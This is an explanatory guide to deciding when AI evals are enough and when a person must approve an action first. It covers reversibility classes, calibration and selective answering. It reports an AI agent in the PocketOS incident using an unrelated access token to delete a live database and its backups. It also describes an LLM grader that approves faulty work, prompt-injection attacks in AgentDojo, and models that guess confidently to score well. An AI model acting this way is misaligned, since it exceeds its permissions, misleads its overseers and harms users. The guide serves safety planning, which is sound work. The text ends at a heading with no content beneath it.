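# When AI evaluations are enough to control risk, and when a human must review first

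## What an evaluation program can show, and what "enough" means

An AI evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test that runs an AI system on chosen inputs and scores what the system does. Teams that build products on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, need evals because ordinary software testing doesn't work well for systems where users can type anything and the same question can get different answers. A team's evaluation program consists of all the tests it runs before and after release, plus its rules for acting on the results. The team must decide whether good results justify letting the system answer customers, or act for them, without a person checking each output. If the team bases its release decision mainly on those results, they are its primary safety signal.

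In a hypothetical example, a customer support assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day. In 1,000 of them, a customer asks for a refund, and the assistant can pay refunds of up to $50 on its own. In another 100, a customer asks it to delete an account. Most of the rest are questions about orders and policies.

In one possible test case for this assistant, a second LLM plays a customer who writes that a $38 order arrived broken and asks for a refund. The assistant works in a copy of the company's systems that contains a matching order. When the conversation ends, one grader checks the database for a $38 refund to the right customer. Another checks that the assistant verified the customer's identity before issuing the refund. A third, an LLM with a written rubric, judges whether the assistant explained the result clearly and followed the refund policy. This test follows a worked example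 in Anthropic's January 2026 engineering post *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, in which the refund limit is $100 and the agent has ten turns to finish.

The database check matters most because an assistant can write that a refund is on its way when no refund exists, and a grader that reads only the conversation would pass it. The test set also needs an order too old for a refund, because a team that tests only for refunds the company owes may end up with an assistant that approves every refund request.

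One successful attempt is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Anthropic recommends measuring how often every attempt succeeds when customers expect a product to behave the same way each time. Grading can also be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench until a researcher found faulty grading and ambiguous tasks. It scored 95% after these were fixed and the setup around the model was made less restrictive. Grading errors that make a system look better than it is are more dangerous for a release decision than those that make it look worse. *Eval Theatre* (Steve, 2026), a blog post on product management, relays Anthropic's experience that Claude, used as a grader without tuning, would find a real fault, then dismiss it and approve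 the work.

### Product evals, benchmarks and the other kinds of evidence

The word "eval" also covers something quite different, the benchmarks on which model companies compare general-purpose models. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on the subject, separate the two in hamel.dev's *AI Evals* with the example of an agent that cancels orders. A product eval checks that the agent picked the right order and waited for the cancellation to succeed before announcing it. A high score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, gives almost no information about that, since the benchmark never touches the company's order system. A model vendor's scores can help a team choose a model. They cannot support the decision to let the assistant pay refunds. (Tests for dangerous capabilities in the models themselves are another matter again, with problems of their own.)

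Tests before release are only one part of an evaluation program. The comparison below mostly follows Anthropic's and adds red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system misbehave.

| Kind of evidence | Where the inputs come from | What it is good for | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | The team writes or collects them | Can run on every change, with no user exposed | Miss what the team did not anticipate |
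| Live experiment (A/B test) | Real users, split between two versions | Compares what users actually achieve | Needs time and traffic; explains little about causes |
| Monitoring | Real traffic after release | Finds failures nobody predicted | Users meet the failure first; there is no answer key |
| Red teaming | Testers looking for weaknesses | Finds failures that ordinary use rarely triggers | Finding nothing does not prove there is nothing |
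| Human review of samples | Conversations that a person reads afterwards | Catches subtle faults and checks the automated graders | Slow, and covers a small share of the traffic |

Red teaming's weakness applies to evaluations in general. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a literature review of safety evaluations, points out that a test can confirm that a model has a capability but can never prove that the capability is absent.

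Human review of samples measures how often the assistant goes wrong, while human review before an action can prevent the error. Someone who reads 200 of yesterday's conversations is too late to stop any refunds in them, but a reviewer who must approve an account deletion can still stop it. Husain and Shankar draw a related distinction on hamel.dev between evaluators, which usually score a response after the fact, and guardrails, which run before the response goes out and can block it. For example, code that rejects any refund above $50 prevents a loss, while a nightly score only measures losses that have already happened.

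### "Enough" is a limit on expected harm

Evals are enough when the evidence supports a stated limit on expected harm without a person checking each output. The basic relation is a multiplication:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × loss per failure

Suppose the assistant wrongly pays 1% of the 1,000 daily refund requests. With the cap in place, the company loses at most 1,000 × 0.01 × $50 = $500 a day. If the company will accept only $100 a day in wrong refunds, it needs a failure rate no higher than 0.2%, and a team can test for that. Supporting such a figure statistically takes more failure-free tests than most people expect. Wrongly refusing a refund may instead lead to a complaint or a lost customer, so a team makes the calculation separately for each kind of failure and adds up the results.

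A 1% failure rate for account deletions means that one customer a day loses an account by mistake. If nobody can restore the account's history, there may be no honest figure for the last term in the calculation.

An eval measures only the failure rate on the inputs the team chose. The number of uses comes from traffic records, and the loss per failure depends on how the company built the system, what it promised its customers and what a court might decide. Gradient Flow's 2026 newsletter *What Workday, OpenAI, and a German court have in common* collects examples of losses that evals did not measure. In one, a German court held a company responsible when its chatbot invented a doctor's medical credentials. A test suite might have recorded that as one wrong answer among many, with no sign that it would be the expensive one. According to the newsletter, the systems in its examples had passed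 their teams' evals, but it does not describe the tests. The cases therefore show that a failure can cost a company more than it expected, but they show much less about how good the testing was.

Other industries reason the same way. According to Intentful's *Tech History*, a personal newsletter, civil aviation sets its limit of roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion by multiplying how likely a failure is by how bad it would be. The newsletter also describes a case in which regulators approved a sensible criterion, the time a pilot needs to react, but the number used for it was wrong and nobody had tested it. Two crashes followed, killing 346 people.

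Expected harm is also an average, so it is the same for a certain loss of $500 as for a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $5 million, though few companies would treat the two alike. A limit on expected harm is therefore much more useful when there is also a limit on the worst single failure.

### Three conditions and two circumstances that defeat them

Evals can serve as the primary safety signal when all three of these conditions hold:

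- A confident error, meaning a wrong output or action that carries no sign of doubt and so prompts nobody to check, has a limited cost.
- Users can absorb the occasional bad output without serious harm.
- The team can notice a bad release and withdraw it quickly.

Either of two circumstances defeats them, however good the test results:

- Someone is trying to cause the failure.
- The harm cannot be undone.

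Each item affects one factor in the multiplication. A limited cost per error caps the loss, and the users' tolerance determines how many failures the company can accept. Quick withdrawal limits how many times a faulty version is used. A fraudster who finds wording that gets a refund paid will use it every time, so a failure rate measured on ordinary customers doesn't predict how often the assistant will fail under attack. If harm is irreversible, neither an apology nor a return to the earlier version reduces the loss. The same assistant can therefore pass for one action and fail for another, so a team has to apply the rule to each action separately.

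This is practitioners' judgement, not a published standard, but others have arrived at similar rules. Prompt Deploy's *When Do I Need Human Review?* takes a team through four gates: how serious a wrong answer would be, whether the decision is reversible, whether people could review everything, and how to pick out the risky cases if they could not. It rates errors in support responses as medium in seriousness and suggests spot-checking 10 to 20% of reversible outputs at that level. For the assistant, even this light review would mean people reading 2,000 to 4,000 conversations a day.

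Nakrani, another practitioner, sorts actions only by harm and reversibility, and wants approval in advance for disbursing funds. A $50 refund disburses funds, but it arguably belongs in a milder category because the payment system's cap keeps the harm small.

*Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation*, teaching material from Aalto University in Finland, also starts from how serious an error would be and whether it can be reversed. It then considers whether the task needs judgement or accountability, and whether it affects a person's rights, safety or important opportunities, which expected harm does not capture well. It distinguishes review, which checks quality, from approval, which preserves a person's authority over the decision. A low failure rate does not justify automating a decision that ought to belong to a person. Prompt Deploy's gates and Aalto's questions leave out attackers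 and the speed of withdrawal, so a team that used only those could approve a refund tool that fraudsters would drain of money.

### The dispute over evals

Practitioners disagree about how far to rely on test results. Willison (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, calls a robust approach to evals the most important thing that separates reliable AI systems from hopeful guesswork. *Introducing AI Evals*, part of Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, presents them as the way to ship with confidence. Husain and Shankar report that error analysis and evaluation took 60 to 80% of development time on their projects. In a 2025 talk published by AI Engineer, Ankur Goyal, who runs the eval company Braintrust, listed OpenAI's Greg Brockman among the enthusiasts.

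Critics mainly complain that a test set contains only what somebody thought of. Raindrop's *Thoughts on Evals* argues that teams add tests after they find failures, so the suite becomes a collection of known problems. Raindrop would keep about 100 tests as a basic check, send a small share of users to the new version and watch what happens. In O'Reilly's *Evals Are Not All You Need*, Aishwarya Naresh Reganti and Kiriti Badam imagine a support bot that does well on its prepared examples, then gets a customer who wants to return something after the dog chewed the box. They also point out that a 95% success rate on 5,000 conversations a day still leaves 250 failures. At that rate, the assistant with 20,000 conversations a day would fail 1,000 times.

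Both sides have a commercial interest, since Goyal's company sells evals, Raindrop sells monitoring (and admits the incentive), and Husain and Shankar charge for their course. The two sides also agree on more than the titles of their pieces suggest. Raindrop tests its own product with evals, and Husain warns in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (hamel.dev) that generic metrics create a false sense of measurement and progress. Reganti and Badam want tests before launch, but as part of a loop in which failures from real use become new tests.

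Researchers and practitioners still disagree about whether tests written in advance predict behavior in real use. The critics have the stronger case, at least for a product whose users can type anything. Their evidence is mostly anecdotal, but the reason such tests can mislead is clear. As Steve notes, test inputs are cleaner than real ones, and the person who wrote them already knew what the failure looked like.

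Shipping and watching, however, assumes that mistakes do little lasting harm before they are fixed. Raindrop argues that companies had to test heavily when software shipped on CD-ROM and a bug could take years to fix, and that they can test less now that a fix takes minutes. This is a good argument about clumsy answers, but a quick fix doesn't help a customer whose account the assistant has already deleted. More testing before launch would not have guaranteed that the account was safe either.

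The most practical part of the critics' case for a release auditor is a pair of checks that Steve proposes for any test suite. The first is to put back a fault that the team has already fixed, run the suite, and see whether the score moves. If it doesn't, the suite is not measuring quality. The second is to ask the team to name the last decision that an eval result changed, such as holding back a release or rejecting a model. A team that can't name one has been basing its release decisions on something other than the evals.

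## Sort the system's actions by whether they can be undone

The support assistant uses the same model to answer questions, pay refunds and delete accounts, but the team can decide separately for each action whether a person must review it first. Ordinary answers can then go out without review, while every deletion waits for a person to review it. A single rule for the whole product would either require people to read 20,000 conversations a day or leave 100 deletions a day unchecked.

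### Restoring a state and making good a loss

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort the actions of AI agents (LLMs that use tools to do things) into four classes. Idempotent actions, such as looking up an order, only read and change nothing. A reversible action has an exact inverse, as when an agent creates a file and then deletes it. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further step can leave things in an acceptable state, such as cancelling a booked ticket for a fee. For an irreversible action there is no such step, or its cost is prohibitive. In their notation, an action *a* is reversible if some action *a*⁻¹ satisfies

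exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) = id

which means that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as if neither had happened.

The paper is about users who change their minds while an agent is working, but its reasoning also applies to mistakes. If the agent only read data, there is nothing to undo. If the action was reversible, the agent can undo it by taking the inverse step. Compensating for a compensable action involves some loss that no algorithm can avoid. After an irreversible action, the agent can no longer fully give the user what they wanted. Each case follows from the definitions of the classes, so the proof doesn't help a team decide which class a real action belongs to.

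Expected harm is the failure rate multiplied by the loss per failure. A better model may fail less often, but only a change to the tools can make a given failure easier to repair and so reduce the loss, for example by adding a way to cancel an order or by delaying an irreversible step.

Zhai and colleagues also propose a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They infer that an agent with a low ratio will take many actions that are hard to undo, but that follows only if it uses the tools for those actions at least as often as its other tools. If the support assistant had three tools, for lookups, refunds and deletions, its ratio would be one third, but refunds and deletions come up in 1,100 of its 20,000 daily conversations, or 5.5%. A team should count how often the assistant uses each tool as well as how many tools it has.

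### Five classes, and what exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026) use a finer scale in *Can You Undo It?* and suggest a policy for each class. The last column here applies their classes to customer support.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the system changes | Act alone | Look up an order |
| R1, restorable | The actor can put the earlier state back exactly | Act, then notify | Edit a private note on a customer's file |
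| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Pay a refund under a cap |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Change a customer's login details |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make it good | Never act alone | Send one customer's address to another |

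If an action has several effects, the one that is hardest to undo determines its class. Any unclassified tool counts as R4, though a person can still authorise an R4 action. A team has to judge severity separately, because the classes describe only recovery, and a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

Exact restoration (R1) requires that the earlier state is fully recorded, that the actor can already write it back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Suppose the assistant changes a delivery address by mistake. If the old address is on record and the assistant can re-enter it, the change can be fully undone at nine in the morning. If a courier picks up the parcel at noon, it no longer can be, even though the record and the assistant's permissions are the same. A log of past changes meets only the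 first requirement.

A disclosure always fails the requirement about outsiders, because people who have read a message still know what it said after a company deletes it from its own systems. Saving a copy first doesn't change that, so the classification rules don't let a team lower a disclosure's rating by doing so. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is also irreversible, because other people keep their copies.

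Researchers disagree about whether ordinary messages can be undone. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi rate any intended delivery of content to outsiders R4. The content matters more than the act of sending, because a correction repairs a wrong delivery date fairly well but does nothing about a leaked home address.

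Restoring an earlier state can also do damage of its own. Imagine that an agent edits a shared file at ten o'clock, a colleague adds a paragraph at eleven, and at noon somebody notices the agent's mistake and restores the version from before ten. The mistake is gone, and so is the colleague's paragraph. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an edit on four versions of a text file:

- Restoring the whole saved file erased the colleague's later work every time.
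- A rule that restored the file only if nobody had touched it since kept the later work, but left the agent's mistake in place for someone to sort out.
- A three-way merge, which compares the saved, edited and current versions, removed the mistake and kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both were on the same line, it stopped and changed nothing.

They found the same problem in a database. The agent created a table, and somebody later added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action by deleting the table also deleted that row, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. This would have passed a recovery test that only compares the database before the action with the database after the undo. For the support assistant, restoring a customer's record from last night's backup could erase an order placed this morning.

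The same action through the same tool may be recoverable in one setting but not in another. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. A team that rates an action R1 should therefore test the recovery on its own systems before relying on it.

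### How far to trust the ratings

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. They rated 333 tools R0 and 115 R4. The R4 tools make up 21% of the total but more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. The ratings are draft judgements made with AI assistance, and the counts don't reflect how often each tool is used.

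Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the draft for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. This is a weak check, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and approved most of the ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions, and the paper does not present it as independent agreement. The pattern of disagreement is still informative. The review confirmed 28 of the 34 sampled R0 tools and 30 of the 34 R4 tools, but only one of the 31 tools that the draft had called restorable, so an auditor should first doubt claims that a change can be reversed. Sufi rated most of the other 30 higher because they left some residue, needed a person to do the recovery, or made changes that outsiders might have seen.

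The paper also examines 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from two public benchmarks. AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in material that the agent reads, and τ²-bench has agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. Without rerunning the agents, the researchers counted the recorded actions that a given policy would have paused for approval. Their own policy required approval before any action rated R2 or higher. It also treated anything an agent sent out after reading data as R4, unless the destination was on an approved list.

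The attacker succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of these to a particular action. Their policy would have stopped all 29, while the simpler rule of asking before every change would have stopped 18. The whole difference comes from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, because their policy also caught 18 when they counted such visits as ordinary reading. With the extra coverage, their policy led to 1,904 requests for approval in 1,209 harmless runs, only slightly more than the 1,895 under the simpler rule.

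The retail runs matter most for a support product. Across the 456 retail runs, each policy required human approval 776 times, or about 1.7 times per run, so the finer classes saved no human work. A likely reason is that the replay allowed no pre-approved budget for compensable actions, so a small refund needed approval just as a deletion did. A replay also cannot show whether people would have approved the right requests, or how much harm the pauses would have prevented.

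### Searching for a way back before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it, instead of giving each tool a fixed label. For every tool that changes something, someone first writes down what would reverse the change, under which conditions, and what would be lost. When the agent proposes an action, the program checks the current state of the database and tries to assemble a sequence of steps that would undo it.

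Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse keeps the full weight that the person gave it for confidence. An inverse that works only under some condition, such as a deadline, keeps its weight if the condition holds and otherwise scores zero. A compensating step loses part of its weight to reflect its cost. If the action uses something up for good or has an effect outside the system, the score is zero. The sequence as a whole gets the score of its weakest step:

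score of the sequence = min(scores of its steps)

The program refuses any action that scores below 0.80. For example, if a compensating step has a confidence weight of 0.95 and a loss of 30%, its score is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, so the agent may not go ahead. Scoring a sequence by its lowest-scoring step is sensible, because one impossible step makes the whole sequence fail. However, the score's accuracy depends on the list that somebody wrote, and finding a sequence does not prove that it will work.

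Kang and colleagues tested this on the three customer-service domains of τ²-bench with six models, attempting 150 runs for each combination of model and domain. The average task reward, a measure of how well the agent completed its tasks, rose in only eight of the 18 combinations. In the airline tasks it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models. In retail it fell for five of the six, including gpt-oss-120B, from 0.455 to 0.213.

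Task reward does not measure prevented harm, so some of the refused actions may have been mistakes worth stopping. But refusal also blocks irreversible actions that the customer wants, such as deleting their account with a shop. Reversibility is more useful for deciding who should check an action than for deciding whether to allow it. POLAR also has a mode that asks the customer to confirm, but the paper reports comparative results only for outright refusal.

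### Why a small share of actions can carry most of the harm

Irreversible actions seem to be rare in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) made through the company's public API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Only 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. Across the whole sample, about 80% of calls came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

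Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. In the checks they could make, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figure for human oversight is probably lower than the reported one. Claude also judged each call in isolation, without seeing how calls combined into longer tasks, and could not reliably tell real actions from tests. Almost half the calls came from software engineering, where agents repeatedly read and edit files. The 0.8% figure is therefore a rough estimate for one company's traffic and does not reliably indicate the rate for any particular product.

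The 0.8% figure is also per call, not per task. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, an agent that made 200 calls during a task would have about an 80% chance of making at least one irreversible call (1 − 0.992²⁰⁰). They are surely not spread evenly, but a long task can still be much riskier than any single call in it.

A small share of calls can account for most of the harm. If errors are equally likely in both groups, irreversible calls that make up 0.8% of the total account for more than half of expected harm once an irreversible error does over 124 times as much harm as a reversible one (0.992 ÷ 0.008). Deletion requests are 0.5% of the assistant's conversations, or 100 a day. Suppose the assistant goes wrong in 1% of conversations of either kind, and that a wrongly deleted account costs $5,000 while other errors cost $10 on average. The deletion requests then account for $5,000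 of expected harm a day, and the other 19,900 conversations for $1,990. The overall success rate of 99% doesn't show that most of the expected harm comes from deletions.

Anthropic also studied how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action. This is reasonable for code that a programmer can test and discard. But an interruption helps only if it comes before the damage is permanent, and an agent can do some kinds of permanent damage within seconds.

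### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, described how an AI agent deleted the company's live database on a Friday afternoon, which the AI Incident Database dates to 24 April 2026. The agent was the code editor Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. By Crane's account, the events ran as follows:

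1. The agent hit a mismatch in login credentials and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
2. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, without knowing that it also allowed deletions.
3. It sent Railway a single delete command. Nothing asked for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.
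4. The volume held the live database and also its backups, so both disappeared together. The most recent backup that PocketOS could find was three months old.

On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of the bookings. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

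Reports conflict on how much data PocketOS recovered. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover data from the past few months. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (ABC News, 30 April), Leib (2026) reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive said Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two making contact on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Full recovery is more likely, because Crane had publicly attacked Railway a day earlier and had no obvious reason to flatter it, and because Techzine's account closely matches what Crane wrote before the data was restored. However, no outside party seems to have checked, and the accounts don't explain how PocketOS combined the recovered database with the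 bookings that people had re-entered over the weekend.

The recovery was possible because Railway also kept off-site copies for disasters. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, explains that the delete command had made the backups look unavailable. It adds that a volume deleted through Railway's web dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while the same deletion sent by a program took effect at once. Earlier that month, an employee had told another customer that a deletion sent by a program was permanent, in Railway's support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026).

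The same deletion therefore belonged in different classes depending on the route and on who had to reverse it, so its name alone wasn't enough to rate it. A user could undo a deletion made through the dashboard for two days. If an agent made the deletion through the programming interface, neither the agent nor Crane could undo it. Railway's engineers could, but only with copies that their customer didn't know about, which fits R3 better than R4.

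According to Crane, the first response from Railway's chief executive included the words "We have evals for this." Abdelwahab says Railway continuously tests its own assistant, which shows destructive changes to a user for review. But the deletion came from another company's agent, which bypassed that assistant and sent its command straight to the programming interface. PocketOS was also using a leading model with written safety rules, which did not prevent the deletion either. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent produced a list of the rules it had broken. Text that a model generates afterwards is poor evidence of what caused its earlier behaviour, although headlines called this list a confession.

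The lasting fix was a change to the tool, as the reasoning in *Revisable by Design* would suggest. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026) announces that deletions sent by programs are now recoverable for 48 hours too, so if another agent makes the same mistake, the customer will have time to reverse it.

### Classifying the assistant's three functions

Most of the assistant's wrong answers are compensable. If it tells a customer that delivery takes three days when it takes five, the message can't be undone, but a correction and perhaps a small credit will usually make up for it. A team that treated every message to an outsider as R4 could not run a support chatbot, so here it has to consider severity as well. The exception is an answer that reveals another customer's personal data, which no correction can repair. The team can prevent most of that risk by designing the assistant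 to retrieve only the logged-in customer's records.

Refunds are also compensable, although the money may never come back. *Revisable by Design* lists a settled payment as irreversible, which is true if the company insists on recovering the $50. If the company is willing to write the money off, its loss is small and known in advance, so the refund fits R2 and its pre-approved budget. The budget needs a daily limit as well as a cap on each refund, because 1,000 wrong refunds of $50 would cost $50,000. If the assistant wrongly refuses a refund, the company can pay it later and apologize.

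The class of an account deletion depends on how the company has built it. If the assistant erases the data immediately and no copy exists, the deletion is R4, and returning the assistant to an earlier version would not restore the account. If an engineer can rebuild the account from a backup, taking care not to overwrite newer data, the deletion is R3. The company could also have the assistant deactivate the account and keep the data for a fixed period. The deletion is then R1 until that period ends, provided the assistant can reactivate the account by itself and nothing has gone to outsiders in the meantime, such as an instruction to a partner company to erase its own copy.

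The period before final erasure has to be longer than customers take to notice a missing account. Two days was enough for PocketOS, whose customers were in trouble by the next morning, but someone who shops twice a year might not notice for months. A company that has promised to erase data must eventually do so, and that final erasure is R4 even if the earlier steps were easier to undo. Until the company has built and tested such a delay, a person should approve each of the 100 daily deletions before it happens.

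## Check that a confident error has a limited cost

A person approves each account deletion, but the team still has to decide whether evals are enough for refunds and ordinary answers. That depends partly on how much harm a confident error can do. Suppose a customer asks whether sale items can be returned. If the assistant says it isn't sure and passes the question to a colleague, the customer knows to wait. But if it says the customer has 90 days to return them, when the limit is 14, the customer has no reason to check and may miss the deadline.

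Nobody complains about the mistake until the refund request fails weeks later. Until then, the complaint figures look good and the assistant repeats the mistake to everyone who asks. The grader may miss it too. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people whose ratings train models often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and using another LLM as the grader makes the problem worse.

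### Calibration, and what an average score hides

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. The model can write its confidence as a number, or the team can estimate it, for example from how often repeated attempts at the same question agree.

Imagine that two versions of the assistant answer the same 1,000 test questions, and that each gets 900 right.

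| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Errors by version A | Errors by version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 500 | 10 | 50 |
| 90% | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| 70% | 200 | 60 | 20 |
| All answers | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

Both versions are 90% accurate, with an average stated confidence of 90%, so the team can't see a problem from either average. But version B makes 50 errors at 98% confidence, five times as many as version A. It is right 90% of the time whatever confidence it states, so the team can't use its confidence to choose which answers to check. A release report should therefore include the number of errors in each confidence band as well as the total.

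### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary evals encourage confident errors. It defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Hallucinations arise partly in early training, when a model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the paper's theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the data contain no mistakes.

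Later training should teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance whenever *p* is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, where *p* is 1/365. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who use such scores to choose between models will tend to choose the ones that guess.

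OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. The newer model was still wrong on 26 of every 48 questions it answered, so its answers were unreliable even though it declined so often.

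The arithmetic of the incentive is hard to dispute, but it is less certain that the incentive is the main reason models still hallucinate. The comparison of scores doesn't show how either model would have behaved if its developers had trained it under different scoring. Either way, if a product team's test suite counts a handover to a colleague as a failure, it will favour the version of the assistant that guesses confidently. The suite should count right answers, wrong answers and handovers separately.

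More recent models are still overconfident. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and stated the scoring rule in each question. When the penalty for a wrong answer was equivalent to three or nine times the credit for a right one, all four models scored below zero, the score they would have received for answering "I don't know" every time.

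The blog Live in the Future reports results for spring 2026 models on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, although the three had similar scores on a general index of ability. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it got about 37% wrong (0.43 × 0.86). These figures are second-hand, but the gaps are large enough that a team should compare models on confident errors as well as on ability.

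A support assistant should do better than this, because it can look up the company's policies instead of relying on the model's training. But this doesn't remove the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

### Answering only above a confidence threshold

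A team can use selective answering, where the assistant answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and a person handles everything else. The share of questions the assistant answers is its coverage. In the table above, version A has an error rate of 10% when it answers everything. With a 90% confidence threshold, its coverage falls to 80% and its error rate to 5% (40 errors in 800 answers). With a 98% threshold, its coverage is 50% and its error rate is 2%. The same rule doesn't help version B, because its error rate stays at 10% at every threshold, even when half the customers wait for a person.

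The right threshold depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Let a right answer gain 1, a wrong answer lose *c* and a handover count as 0. If the probability that the answer is right is *p*, answering is worthwhile when

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 75% when the harm is three times the benefit, and to 90% when it is nine times. Handing over can also do harm, for example if some customers give up waiting. If that harm is *h* and the harm from a wrong answer is *c*, both measured as multiples of the benefit of a right answer, the threshold falls to (*c* − *h*) / (1 + *c*).

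Suppose a right answer about returns saves the company $4 of staff time and a wrong one costs it $76. Then *c* is 19 and the threshold is 95%, so either version of the assistant would answer only the 500 questions on which it states 98% confidence. With version A, the company gains an average of $2.40 per answer (0.98 × $4 − 0.02 × $76), or $1,200 in all. With version B, it loses an average of $4 per answer (0.90 × $4 − 0.10 × $76), or $2,000 in all. Both versions follow the same rule and have the same overall accuracy, but the company would be better off if version B answered nothing.

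A team can correct some miscalibration. If answers with a stated confidence of 98% are consistently right 90% of the time, the team can treat them as 90% answers until a new model or a new kind of question changes the pattern. This correction doesn't work for Version B because its answers are equally accurate in every confidence band.

Selective answering reduces errors in practice. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer a question twice, then asked the same model whether the two answers agreed. If they didn't, the question counted as unanswered. Errors fell for every model, but so did accuracy, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the improvement. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method raised every model's score at every penalty.

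Checking that two of a model's answers agree doesn't catch a mistake the model makes both times. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers can be familiar human misconceptions as well as random guesses. If a support assistant's documents included an out-of-date returns policy, the assistant would give the same wrong answer every time.

Training a model to decline to answer can also help. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) tested this on Llama and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than those behind most commercial assistants. The area under the curve of error rate against coverage (the share of questions answered) was 7% to 28% lower than for a model that did not select which answers to give. The models declined about seven times when they would have been wrong for every time they would have been right.

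### Agents that act first and refuse afterwards

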